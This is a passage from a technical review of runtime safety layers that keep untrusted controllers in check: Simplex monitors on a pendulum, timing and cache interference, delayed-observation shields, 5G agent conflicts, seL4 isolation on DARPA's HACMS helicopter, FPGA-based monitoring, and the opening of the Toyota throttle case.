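- *SafetyMonitor* runs every 2 ms and decides which controller is in charge.
- *Control* runs every 4 ms. It reads the sensors, sends the state to Linux, runs the fallback, collects the network's command and drives the motor.
- *Stream* sends telemetry every 10 ms.
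- *Interface* runs every 20 ms and contains part of the switching logic.

The fallback is a standard linear controller, whose command is a weighted sum of the four deviations from the upright position. No formula gives the exact set of states from which it can recover the pole, so Nesti and colleagues approximate this set with an ellipsoid that lies inside it. They treat a state x as recoverable if its *instability index*, xᵀPx, is below 1. They chose the 4 × 4 matrix P by optimisation to make the ellipsoid as large as possible.

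In a simplified example with invented numbers, the index could be (angle/10)² + (speed/50)², with the angle in degrees and the speed in degrees per second. A pole that leans 6 degrees and falls at 30 degrees per second has an index of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and is recoverable. At the same lean and 45 degrees per second, the index is 1.17, and the monitor switches to the fallback.

Control returns to the network only when the index drops below 0.1, a threshold the researchers chose by experiment. The wide gap between 0.1 and 1 keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

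The monitor also checks whether the network's command is fresh. The port holds only the latest message, so if no new one has arrived, Linux has missed its deadline and the fallback can take over. VeriPhy's loop had no protection against a controller that never responds.

When somebody pushed the pole hard, the network drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back to near vertical, and the network then resumed control.

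### A margin of 24 microseconds

Nesti and colleagues timed the steps over 10,000 samples.

| Step | Shortest (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.789 | 2.387 |
| Read the network's command | 1.694 | 3.179 |
| Compute the instability index | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| Run the switching logic | 0.113 | 3.124 |
| Send the state to Linux | 1.697 | 3.693 |
| Full trip through Linux and the network | 288.579 | 3,975.657 |

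The longest trip through Linux left about 24 µs of the 4,000 µs control period unused, a margin of 0.6 per cent. That trip took almost 14 times as long as the shortest, although the network performs the same arithmetic every time.

The narrow margin threatens performance more than safety because it comes from the untrusted network. The longest times of the other five steps total less than 13 µs. If the network is late, the freshness check should hand control to the fallback, so the pendulum loses some performance but doesn't fall.

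The 10,000 samples are weak evidence of how often the network will be in charge. At one sample per cycle, they cover only 40 seconds of operation. Even if none of 10,000 independent samples were late, the true rate of late commands could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 900,000 cycles in an hour, that would mean about 270 late commands an hour. The uncertainty is larger still because the samples aren't independent. For example, a Linux background job that starts once an hour could delay many cycles in a row but never run during a 40-second test.

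The table also leaves out the parts of the end-to-end latency that come from the sensors and the motor. The chip samples the angle sensors 16,000 times a second, so a reading may already be 62.5 µs old when *Control* picks it up. That delay alone is longer than the 24 µs margin.

To bound a worst-case execution time, the analyst has to consider every path through the code and assume the least favourable state of the hardware on each. This is feasible for an instability index, which takes a few dozen multiplications and no open-ended loops, but not realistic for Linux and a neural-network framework. The design that Nesti and colleagues chose is therefore sensible, because it needs a bound only for the side that computes the index. However, they published measurements rather than a bound for that side too.

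### How programs on other cores slow the monitor down

Even a careful analysis of the monitor's code can give the wrong answer if it treats the monitor's core as a separate computer. The cores on such a chip usually share a *cache*, a small fast memory that holds recently used data, and they always share the path to main memory. A program on one core can push another program's data out of the cache, and the other program then has to wait in a queue to fetch it again. A partition that protects only memory contents doesn't prevent this delay, because neither program has accessed anything it shouldn't.

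*SP-IMPact* (Costa, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a chip from the same Zynq family under a different hypervisor, Bao. An image-processing benchmark took 4.37 ms alone and 9.83 ms (2.25 times as long) when the other three cores wrote continuously to a one-megabyte block of memory.

The usual remedy is to divide the cache. In that experiment, giving the benchmark two of eight shares cut the slowdown only to 1.94, and four shares cut it to 1.80, because the programs still competed for the memory bus. Even with no competing program, the benchmark ran 1.45 times slower with two shares than with the whole cache.

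Dividing the cache can make interference from other cores worse. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, tested a program that tracks objects in video on a Rockchip RK3568 processor while another core wrote to memory. The program slowed by a factor of 1.59 with an undivided cache, 1.63 with half the cache to itself and 2.8 with a quarter. A program with less cache fetches more from main memory, where dividing the cache doesn't protect it. On a newer chip from the same maker, the same program never slowed by more than 10 per cent. Engineers therefore can't carry a timing argument over from one chip or configuration to another.

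CLARE can divide the cache and limit each side's memory traffic, but Nesti and colleagues report no pendulum timings under a deliberate memory overload. Their monitor would probably still meet its deadline under one. Its matrix and state amount to 20 numbers, which fit easily in its core's small private cache, and Pradhan and colleagues found that programs of that kind suffer no interference from other cores. Even a 2.25-fold slowdown would raise the monitor's time only from 13 µs to about 29 µs, but the trip through Linux has no comparable timing margin.

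Graphics processors add a further source of delay. The pendulum's network has only 769 adjustable numbers and runs on ordinary cores, but a large vision network needs an accelerator. *PairSight* (2026) models the running time of an operation on a shared graphics processor as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss (L_base + Q_shared)

where N_miss is the number of accesses that go to shared cache and memory, L_base is the time each takes on an idle chip, and Q_shared is the queueing delay that other programs add. Suppose that an operation needs 1 ms of computing and makes 10,000 such accesses at 100 nanoseconds each. It takes 2 ms alone. If a neighbour adds another 100 nanoseconds of queueing to each access, it takes 3 ms. An operation that computes a lot and fetches little would hardly notice the same neighbour.

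Engineers can estimate a program's worst-case execution time by measurement or by analysis. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) runs each program alongside others written to overload one part of the chip, such as the memory bus, and compares its execution time with its time when run alone. This reveals large slowdowns, but the longest time observed may not be the longest possible. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) instead computes execution-time bounds that include cache interference from other cores. These bounds account only for the parts of the chip that the analysis models, and Costa and colleagues point out that existing analyses tend to cover the cache and bus but omit other shared parts, such as interrupt controllers.

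### Calculating response times

Suppose that engineers do have a trustworthy execution-time bound for every task. A task may still finish late because it has to wait for others on the same core. Under fixed priorities, the processor always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. The worst response time of task i, from its release to its completion, is the smallest solution of

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

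where the sum covers every task j with a higher priority than i. C is a task's worst-case execution time, T is its period, and the brackets mean rounding up. The rounded term counts how often task j can start before task i has finished. Tasks that lock shared data need an extra term for the time they block one another.

Because Rᵢ appears on both sides of the equation, the engineer starts with Rᵢ = Cᵢ on the right and substitutes each result back in until the value stops changing. If the value exceeds the deadline before then, the task is not guaranteed to meet it.

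The periods in the table below come from the pendulum experiment. The execution times are invented, and are much longer than the measured ones so that the tasks interfere with each other.

| Task | Period and deadline | Execution time (invented) | Worst response | Worst response if all execution times grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyMonitor | 2 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Control | 4 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.4 ms | 2.7 ms |
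| Stream | 10 ms | 2.0 ms | 3.8 ms | misses deadline |
| Interface | 20 ms | 2.5 ms | 9.5 ms | misses deadline |

For *Interface*, the calculation starts at 2.5 ms. In that time *SafetyMonitor* can start twice and the other two tasks once each, which gives 2.5 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 6.3 ms. The next rounds give 8.1, 9.5 and 9.5 ms, so the result is 9.5 ms, where the value stops changing.

These tasks keep the processor busy 77.5 per cent of the time. The simple load rule guarantees that four tasks will meet all their deadlines only up to about 75.7 per cent, so it cannot determine whether these tasks will, but the response-time equation can.

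The last column shows that, with interference from other cores, *SafetyMonitor* and *Control* would still meet their deadlines but the low-priority tasks could miss theirs. This is acceptable only if nothing essential runs at low priority. In the real system, *Interface* contains part of the switching logic. If switching to the fallback needs any step in that task, the deadline for that step is 20 ms rather than 2 ms.

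Response times also determine the delay between a dangerous state and the fallback's first command. With the invented numbers, this delay can reach 7.8 ms, not counting delays in the sensors and the motor. The state may leave the recoverable set just after *SafetyMonitor* has read it, in which case the monitor's next run starts up to 2 ms later and finishes within 0.4 ms. *Control* may have just read the old decision, in which case its next run starts up to 4 ms later and finishes within 1.4 ms. If both tasks always start at the same instant, the maximum delay falls to 5.4 ms. Designers sometimes add to such a delay on purpose. Uber, for example, programmed the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to suppress braking for one second.

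### Testing the present state instead of the next one

The pendulum's monitor checks whether the current state lies inside the ellipsoid. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require checking the predicted next state, because a bad command could put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state before the next check.

Simplex designs normally look one control interval ahead, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that this keeps a system that starts in the recoverable set there forever. Without this prediction, the inductive step is missing, and the proof shows only that the fallback will succeed if the pendulum is inside the ellipsoid when the fallback takes over. In NASA's framework, the missing proof obligation is that the linking condition G still holds when the monitor reacts.

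Nesti and colleagues say they left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in extensive experiments.

The argument from time is hard to accept, because a linear prediction of the next state takes about as many multiplications as the index, which needed less than 0.4 µs. The argument from the ellipsoid's size is better. In a simulation that sampled the edge of the ellipsoid and varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent, the fallback never failed. So there is some room outside the ellipsoid, but nobody has measured whether it is larger than the distance the network can push the pendulum before the fallback acts. The absence of failures in experiments, like a longest observed time, does not rule out a worse case that was not tested.

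A designer can avoid predictions by having the monitor switch to the fallback early enough to allow for one control interval under any command, as in NASA's vehicle example. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes such a buffer for ellipsoid tests. If the index could rise by at most 0.15 before the fallback acts, the monitor would switch at 0.85 instead of 1. The buffer has to cover the whole delay from measurement to motor, which was almost two control periods in the worked example.

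### A rover with a slower clock

Nesti and colleagues used the same architecture on a small rover that drives down a corridor. A laser scanner measures distances ten times a second, so everything runs with a period of 100 ms. The monitor defines three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stops the rover until a person approves a restart.

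The layer worked in every reported test. The rover stopped in time when driven at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of it, the stop command came within one 100 ms period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones held the rover back wherever it got too close to the walls.

The zones at the sides are too small for the rover to brake within them from top speed, because larger ones would have stopped it constantly in a corridor two metres wide. The researchers justify the smaller zones by noting that the network's output can't exceed 1 m/s. But that limit is a property of the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed it. Protection at the sides therefore depends on how the untrusted controller behaves.

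The timing evidence is also of a weaker kind, although the margin is wider. More than 99 per cent of messages made the round trip between the two sides in 10 µs or less, and the safety program met its deadline in all 3,000 recorded runs. But the rover's safety layer runs on a stripped-down Linux with ROS 2, a large set of robotics software that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and its worst-case timing is hard to bound.

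### Fitting the check to the time available

The ellipsoid must exclude every state in which the fallback would need more than the motor can deliver, and its shape also excludes other recoverable states. Computing a finer description in advance soon becomes impossible. Bak and colleagues calculate that a grid with 100 divisions in each of 11 dimensions has 10²² points. Checking them all at one microsecond per simulation would take 317 million years.

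*Real-time reachability* computes only what the monitor needs at the moment. The system may leave the ellipsoid only if an onboard calculation shows that the fallback will bring it back inside without breaking any limit on the way. The calculation draws a box around all the states the system might be in. It then computes how fast each face of the box could move, moves the faces in or out accordingly, and repeats this in small time steps. The box always contains every possible state, but large steps make it bigger than necessary.

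If time remains before the deadline after the first pass, the method halves the step and starts again, improving the answer until time runs out. As a simplified one-dimensional example, suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and grows for one second at a rate equal to its own size, and that any value above 3 is unsafe. The method assumes the fastest growth possible within each step.

| Step size | Upper limit after one second | Result |
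|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.00 | may be unsafe |
| 0.25 s | 3.16 | may be unsafe |
| 0.125 s | 2.91 | safe |
| exact value | 2.72 | safe |

Stopping the refinement early is safe here because it can only make the monitor switch unnecessarily. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) supports this with a lemma that the computed set contains every trajectory the model allows.

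In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) found that, for an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the untrusted controller could run in a region 227 per cent larger than with the ellipsoid alone. In simulations, the greatest possible gain was 247 per cent. The journal version, published under the same title in 2016, describes running the method on small embedded processors.

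The method still needs a guarantee that the first pass finishes and the last one stops in time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes one-tenth-scale race cars that ran the method under ordinary Linux. Their program estimated that each pass would take twice as long as the previous one and stopped if the estimate exceeded the remaining time. The researchers accepted occasional missed deadlines in exchange for more passes.

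*WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* replaces the estimate with a bound. One setting controls both the precision and the maximum number of steps, so the program can choose a precision whose worst-case running time fits the time left. The smallest bound on an Infineon microcontroller was 32.861 ms, which would fit within the rover's 100 ms period but is 16 times the period of the pendulum's monitor. A faster chip would help, but its shared caches would make the bound harder to establish. Black-Box Simplex avoids the problem because its machine follows a stored plan while a slow check runs.

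### Shields that act on old observations

Some delays remain even if every task meets its deadline. A camera or a radio link may deliver information that is half a second old. The shield must then choose an action without knowing the present state.

Suppose the robot on the slippery platform was at speed 1 with six free cells in front of it and kept its speed. It now has five free cells, or four if it slid. If the shield observes five free cells, it can let the robot accelerate to speed 2, because every outcome lies in the winning region. With four, accelerating and then sliding would leave the robot at speed 2 with one free cell, which is a losing state. A shield that receives its observations one turn late can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to block acceleration in both.

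Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields for observations that arrive up to δ steps late. The shield remembers the last δ actions and allows a new one only if it is safe for every state that those actions could have led to. A direct computation grows exponentially with δ. They reduce the work by increasing the delay one step at a time and discarding every state from which safety can't be guaranteed at a shorter delay, since it can't be guaranteed at a longer one either.

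They tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with cars made to drive recklessly and time steps of half a second. Longer delays made the shields brake earlier. In a scenario with pedestrians, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. No car hit another or broke the pedestrian rule. But the pedestrian shields occasionally reached states for which they had no safe action, because the model had rounded positions and speeds to a coarse grid. The theorem's guarantee did not apply in those states, so the only evidence of safety there came from the simulations.

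Delay also costs performance. In a simpler test, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The same calculation can produce a latency budget. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the *controllability* of a state as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. A designer can therefore calculate how much delay each state tolerates before the sensors and network are chosen. However, the time steps must be short enough to represent the delay, and the calculation needs more steps when they are shorter.

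### Mobile networks: a loop of seven seconds

Mobile networks have much longer delays, and the untrusted controllers there may work against each other. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two agents with simple fixed rules on a 5G test system with simulated radio. One enlarged the share of radio capacity reserved for urgent traffic whenever that traffic was slow. The other saved energy by shrinking the total capacity whenever part of it was idle. The second agent treated the extra capacity reserved by the first as idle, so it cut capacity and slowed the urgent traffic again.

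Delay makes this conflict worse because an agent that can't yet see the effect of its last change makes another one in the same direction. The researchers measured how long a command took to reach the radio scheduler. Over 750 samples, the median was 264.7 ms, which is 66 times the pendulum's control period, and the maximum was 338.9 ms. They estimated the delay of the whole loop at roughly seven seconds, including the agents' five-second cycle and about a second for measurement.

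The five-second cycle accounts for most of the loop time and delivery for about 4 per cent, so their figures don't support their claim that the delivery path is the bottleneck.

Their safety layer, AURA, checks every proposed change before it reaches the network. It rejects changes that break fixed limits, changes that are too small to matter, and changes to any setting altered in the past eight seconds. This wait is longer than the loop delay, so each new decision can take the previous change into account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prove that, with this rule, the changes eventually stop at an acceptable setting. The proof needs a true upper limit on the loop delay, but the seven-second figure combines measurements with an estimate.

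In the tests, AURA reduced the swings in total capacity from 8.4 units to 0.4. Ordinary traffic fell below its minimum speed in 0.3 per cent of measurements, compared with 40.2 per cent without AURA. Urgent traffic missed its target slightly more often, in 92.9 per cent of measurements instead of 84.5, though it missed in more than 80 per cent under every arrangement, including one with no agents. The tests provide little evidence about the effect of the waiting time, because AURA rejected only 11 of the 548 rejected proposals for coming too soon. It rejected the other 537 for breaking the fixed limits.

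Al-Eryani's result about corrupted measurements in mobile networks assumed a monitor that reacts immediately. With the measured delay of a quarter of a second between decision and effect, the trigger region would have to shrink by as much as the network's load can change in that time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) lists safety layers that account for latency among the open problems of AI-run networks. Commands in these networks also travel by several routes, and the file-based path in this experiment may be slower or faster than the one an operator would use, so the delay needs to be measured separately for each route.

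## Keeping untrusted software away from flight control: seL4 on an unmanned helicopter

Every proof described so far assumes condition 6, that the advanced controller cannot alter, starve or bypass the safety layer. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with proofs that cover much of this condition. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and determines what every other program may do with it. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000, because file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

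The best-documented trial of seL4 on an aircraft came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's largest test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot who can override the computers.

### Rebuilding the helicopter's software

The Little Bird has two main computers. The flight computer moves the controls. The mission computer receives commands from the ground, passes them to the flight computer and manages a camera. In 2013, a team of professional penetration testers hired by DARPA attacked the original aircraft. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

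The original mission software was a single application of about 87,000 lines running on Linux, with no internal barriers. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes how Boeing and its partners rebuilt it in stages. They first ran the old software and its Linux system as a guest on seL4, which added no protection but let them divide the software afterwards. They then moved the code for routes and flight commands out of Linux and rewrote it in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors such as writing past the end of an array. The camera software and the data recorder stayed largely as they were, each in its own Linux partition. One new component accepted commands only from authenticated ground stations, and another checked which commands each station was allowed to give. Boeing's engineers, rather than verification researchers, did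 most of this work.

They also added a small runtime safety layer, a geo-fence, which rejects any planned route that leaves a permitted rectangle. During flight, its monitor compares the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary. If the helicopter is about to cross, the geo-fence triggers the fallback, which is to loiter inside the rectangle.

The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, rather than seL4, and its innermost control loop remained the old C code. The partitions on the mission computer protected the flight computer only by limiting which messages could reach it.

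### What the testers received and what they reached

For the rebuilt aircraft, the testers received all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and administrator rights inside the camera's Linux partition. They therefore started as an attacker who had already broken into the weakest part. They tried to reach the rest of the mission computer but did not get out of the partition.

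Boeing repeated the comparison in flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Malicious code that entered through a maintenance device could take over the camera under the old software. Under the new software, it stayed in the data recorder's partition and reached neither the camera nor the flight functions.

In the second attack on that flight, Boeing altered the camera software to report a point outside the permitted area. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point the camera is aimed at, so the camera software legitimately influences the route. Isolation did not stop this attack, because the false point travelled over an authorised channel and a kernel cannot check whether a permitted message is true. The geo-fence halted the helicopter before it reached the boundary. The geo-fence also depends on the partitions, because without them the camera software could have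 rewritten the boundary.

A quadcopter built for the same programme was tested in a similar way in April 2017. The attackers again started inside a Linux partition. On a version with a known weakness, they found the cryptographic keys in memory, replaced them and flew the quadcopter away. On the seL4 version, they saw only blank memory. They then overloaded the partition until Linux crashed, which also stopped the camera software. Telemetry and ground control kept working, and the operator restarted the partition within seconds.

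These are good results against a well-informed opponent, but only a proof can cover the attacks that nobody tried.

### How capabilities confine a component

A program on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a *capability* for that resource. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, with a set of rights to that object. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, so a program cannot forge one.

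Suppose a designer puts an advanced controller and a monitor on the same computer. The controller gets capabilities for its own memory and for sending messages on one channel. The monitor gets capabilities for its own memory, for receiving from that channel, and for the device registers that drive the motor. If the controller tries to write to the motor's registers or the monitor's memory, the attempt fails because the controller has no capability for either.

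Several machine-checked proofs support this argument:

- *Functional correctness*: the kernel's C code behaves only as its specification allows. This rules out crashes and memory errors in the verified code. The first version of this proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C.
- *Authority confinement*: no component ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it, however long the system runs.
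- *Integrity*: no component can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change. Outside its own memory, the controller in the example can affect only the monitor's message buffer and the state of the monitor's thread, for instance by waking it.
- *Confidentiality*: no component can learn another's data without permission, except through differences in timing, which the proof leaves out.
- *Binary correctness*: the compiled machine code does what the C code does. This is translation validation, as in CopilotVerifier, but it extends to the machine code that runs.

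Integrity matters most to a safety layer because it prevents two of the three threats in condition 6. With integrity enforced, the controller cannot alter the monitor or bypass it to reach the motor.

seL4 also prevents one program from using up the kernel's memory at another's expense. The kernel never allocates memory on its own account. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory from its own share.

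### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which these theorems hold:

- The processor works as specified. Radiation or physical tampering can break this assumption.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, including the code that manages caches and address translation.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound initial state.
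- Devices with *direct memory access* are absent or behave correctly.

The assumption about direct memory access is the one most likely to affect a learned controller. Network cards, cameras and graphics processors often copy data directly into memory, bypassing the hardware that checks the processor's accesses. A program that controls such a device could make it overwrite the kernel. Many chips have a second unit that checks accesses by devices, called an IOMMU or system MMU. seL4 can use this unit, but the proof doesn't cover it in any verified version of the kernel.

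The defect record suggests that these assumptions deserve more attention than the theorems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since the first proof in 2009. In the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code and assumption outside the proofs, including the start-up code, and an audit in 2026 found more. The Foundation's *seL4 News* describes version 17.0.0 as mainly fixing issues in code the proofs don't cover, and credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of them.

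The designer must also configure the system correctly. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't give a team a verified kernel, and that building on a verified kernel doesn't make their system isolated. If someone mistakenly gives the advanced controller a capability for the motor, the kernel will correctly let it drive the motor. This mistake is easy to make when configuring the system by hand, because a system the size of the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities.

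The HACMS teams therefore generated the configuration from a diagram of components and connections. Their tool, CAmkES, also produces a proof that the generated capabilities allow only the connections in the diagram. It also proves some of the communication code correct, but only if the component at the other end is well behaved. That proof doesn't apply to links with a Linux partition, where it would be most useful to a safety layer, so the trusted component has to check every message from such a link itself.

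### Isolation in time

The integrity theorem concerns the contents of memory. An untrusted program can still stop the monitor from running on time by keeping the processor busy, without changing the monitor's memory. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, also counts it as an integrity violation when a less critical program makes a more critical one miss its deadline.

The simplest case is a high-priority task that never pauses, so lower-priority tasks never run. A version of this happened by accident on the HACMS team's quadcopter. A high-priority driver failed to clear an interrupt, the signal a device uses to request attention, so the interrupt kept recurring. Other tasks fell behind until the quadcopter failed. The fault appeared only when the full software was running. Diagnosing and fixing it took at least a person-month, and the team finished only two weeks before a demonstration.

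Giving the monitor the highest priority solves the problem if the monitor runs only briefly, like the pendulum's, but a longer task can't always have the highest priority. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 ms of processor time in every 100 ms. If nothing could interrupt the loop, the computer might lose network packets. The network driver therefore needs a higher priority than the loop, although the driver is less critical, and a faulty driver could then stop the loop from running.

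A version of seL4 for *mixed-criticality systems* (MCS), in which critical and less critical tasks share a processor, addresses this with scheduling budgets. Processor time becomes a resource that requires a capability, and the capability states how much time a task may use in each period. In Heiser's example the driver gets 2 µs in every 10 µs. Once it has used them, it has to wait for the next period. With this limit, the response-time equation for the loop, in microseconds, is

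R = 20,000 + 2⌈R/10⌉

and its smallest solution is R = 25,000. The loop finishes within 25 ms whatever the driver does, if no other task has a higher priority. This leaves out the time the processor spends switching between the two, which it may have to do 2,500 times.

A task could also get round its budget by asking a shared service to do lengthy work for it. The MCS kernel can charge the service's time to the task that asked.

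Budgets limit how long an untrusted task runs, but the task can still delay the monitor through a shared cache or memory bus, as in the experiments on Zynq and Rockchip processors. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards proofs that deal with shared caches. For now, a designer has to measure or bound these delays separately.

The kernel can delay the monitor because it runs with interrupts switched off, so a new interrupt may have to wait for the current operation to finish. The HACMS researchers proved that this wait is at most 1 ms on a 572 MHz ARM11 processor, provided that no long-running operations occur after start-up. That is half the 2 ms period of the pendulum's monitor. The limit isn't guaranteed for the HACMS vehicles, because they used newer chips and Arm had stopped publishing the instruction timings the analysis needs.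 Heiser reports that researchers have since redone the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### Which versions of the kernel have proofs

seL4 runs on many processors and in many configurations, and each needs its own proofs. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the Foundation's announcements up to October 2026, and the results on compiled code in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. "Guest systems" means that the verified version can host an unmodified operating system such as Linux.

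| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code | Guest systems | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 64-bit Intel | yes | no | no | no | no |

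Two of these entries date from 2026, when the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and the functional correctness proof for the MCS version on RISC-V.

No row offers everything a safety layer beside a Linux partition would need. The 64-bit Arm version can host Linux and has the security proofs, but its budgets are unverified. The RISC-V version with verified budgets lacks the security proofs and cannot host Linux. Proofcraft plans to carry the budget proof over to 64-bit Arm. All the proofs assume a single core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules verification of a multicore design to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

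Even a complete proof of the MCS kernel would show only that it enforces budgets as specified. A separate response-time calculation is needed to determine whether a particular set of budgets lets the monitor meet its deadline. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a project to build a general method for such arguments.

The Little Bird fits none of the rows. Its mission computer had an Intel Core i7, and seL4 used that chip's virtualisation features to host Linux. In 2017 the proof for 64-bit Intel processors was unfinished, and the current one still excludes virtualisation features. The Foundation lists these features among the unverified parts in which developers have found defects. The claim that the camera software couldn't escape therefore rested on the design, a kernel closely related to a proved one, and the testers' failure to break it. The quadcopter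 was better covered because its mission computer used a 32-bit Arm chip for which the programme completed a functional correctness proof that included hosting guest systems.

### Putting the monitor on its own device

Even with a verified kernel, the advanced controller and the monitor still share a processor. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) argue in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that a safety layer inside the application, even a formally verified one, is still exposed to errors in the operating system and the processor. Their System-Level Simplex moves the monitor and the fallback to a separate FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can configure.

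*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapts this design to protect a machine after an attacker has taken over its controller. Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings, motivated the work. In the prototype, called the Secure System Simplex Architecture, an ordinary Linux computer balances an inverted pendulum on a cart and sends a command 50 times a second. An FPGA reads the sensors, passes the readings to the computer and receives its command. The FPGA also runs the fallback controller and decides which of the two commands goes to the motor. Someone with administrator rights on the computer can therefore propose commands but cannot force the FPGA to use them.

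The FPGA checks the computer's timing as well as the state of the pendulum. The computer sends the FPGA a message at the start and end of each control calculation, and more messages while idle. The calculation normally takes between 4.8 and 5.4 µs, and the FPGA accepts anything from 4.6 to 5.7 µs. If a message comes too early or too late, the fallback takes over.

To imitate an intrusion, Mohan and colleagues added a loop of meaningless arithmetic to the controller. Even the shortest loop took the calculation outside the accepted range, so the FPGA could detect it within 5.7 µs. They also tested the ordinary Simplex check, which looks only at the pendulum. When an intruding program applied full voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest, this check needed five control cycles, or 100 ms. (The paper's table of results gives 10 ms, which doesn't fit five cycles at 50 Hz.)

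The timing check gives an early warning, but safety depends on the slower check of the pendulum, because malicious code that takes the right amount of time will pass the timing check. Mohan and colleagues state that the FPGA would catch any change of more than 0.6 µs, but their accepted range is wider. A calculation that normally takes 4.8 µs could take 0.9 µs longer, about 2,400 processor cycles, and still be accepted. The computer also sends the timing messages itself, so an intruder who knew the schedule could try to send them at the expected moments.

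Each message takes the computer only 0.05 µs. The extra device and the restrictions on the controller are bigger drawbacks. The researchers switched off interrupts during the calculation and shut down one processor core to reduce cache interference. Some runs still took much longer than normal because other devices were using the same connection, and such a run would presumably trigger the fallback unnecessarily. The method suits a short calculation that takes almost the same time in every cycle, so it would be a poor fit for the neural network on the Zynq chip, whose cycle times vary widely.

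A fallback on a second device may also need the first device's state at the time it failed. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a later prototype in which one hardware unit takes over from another. The prototype detected the failure, started the fallback and restored 256 bits of internal state within 5 ms, slightly longer than one 4 ms control cycle.

Separate processors protect the monitor from a crashed operating system, a task that uses more than its share of resources or a full cache, without requiring a proof about a kernel, but the rest of the machine is still shared. In the pendulum prototype, both controllers and the monitor use the same two sensors, one for the pendulum's angle and one for the cart's position. All the readings pass through one small microcontroller, which also carries the commands to the only motor. If the angle reading is wrong, both controllers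 and the monitor use the wrong value, and if the microcontroller stops, neither controller can move the cart. Two boards with a common power supply would also both fail if that supply failed.

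## A safety check inside the task it checks: Toyota's throttle control

The engine computer of the 2005 Toyota Camry had two chips, one to run the engine and a second to monitor the first. But most of the protection against a runaway throttle ran on the first chip, much of it inside the program that controlled the throttle. One fault could therefore stop both the throttle control and its safety checks, which condition 7 rules out.

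The design became public through a fatal crash. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the brakes did not stop it. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), which is sharply critical of Toyota, she pulled the parking brake and the car left a 150-foot skid mark. It still crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

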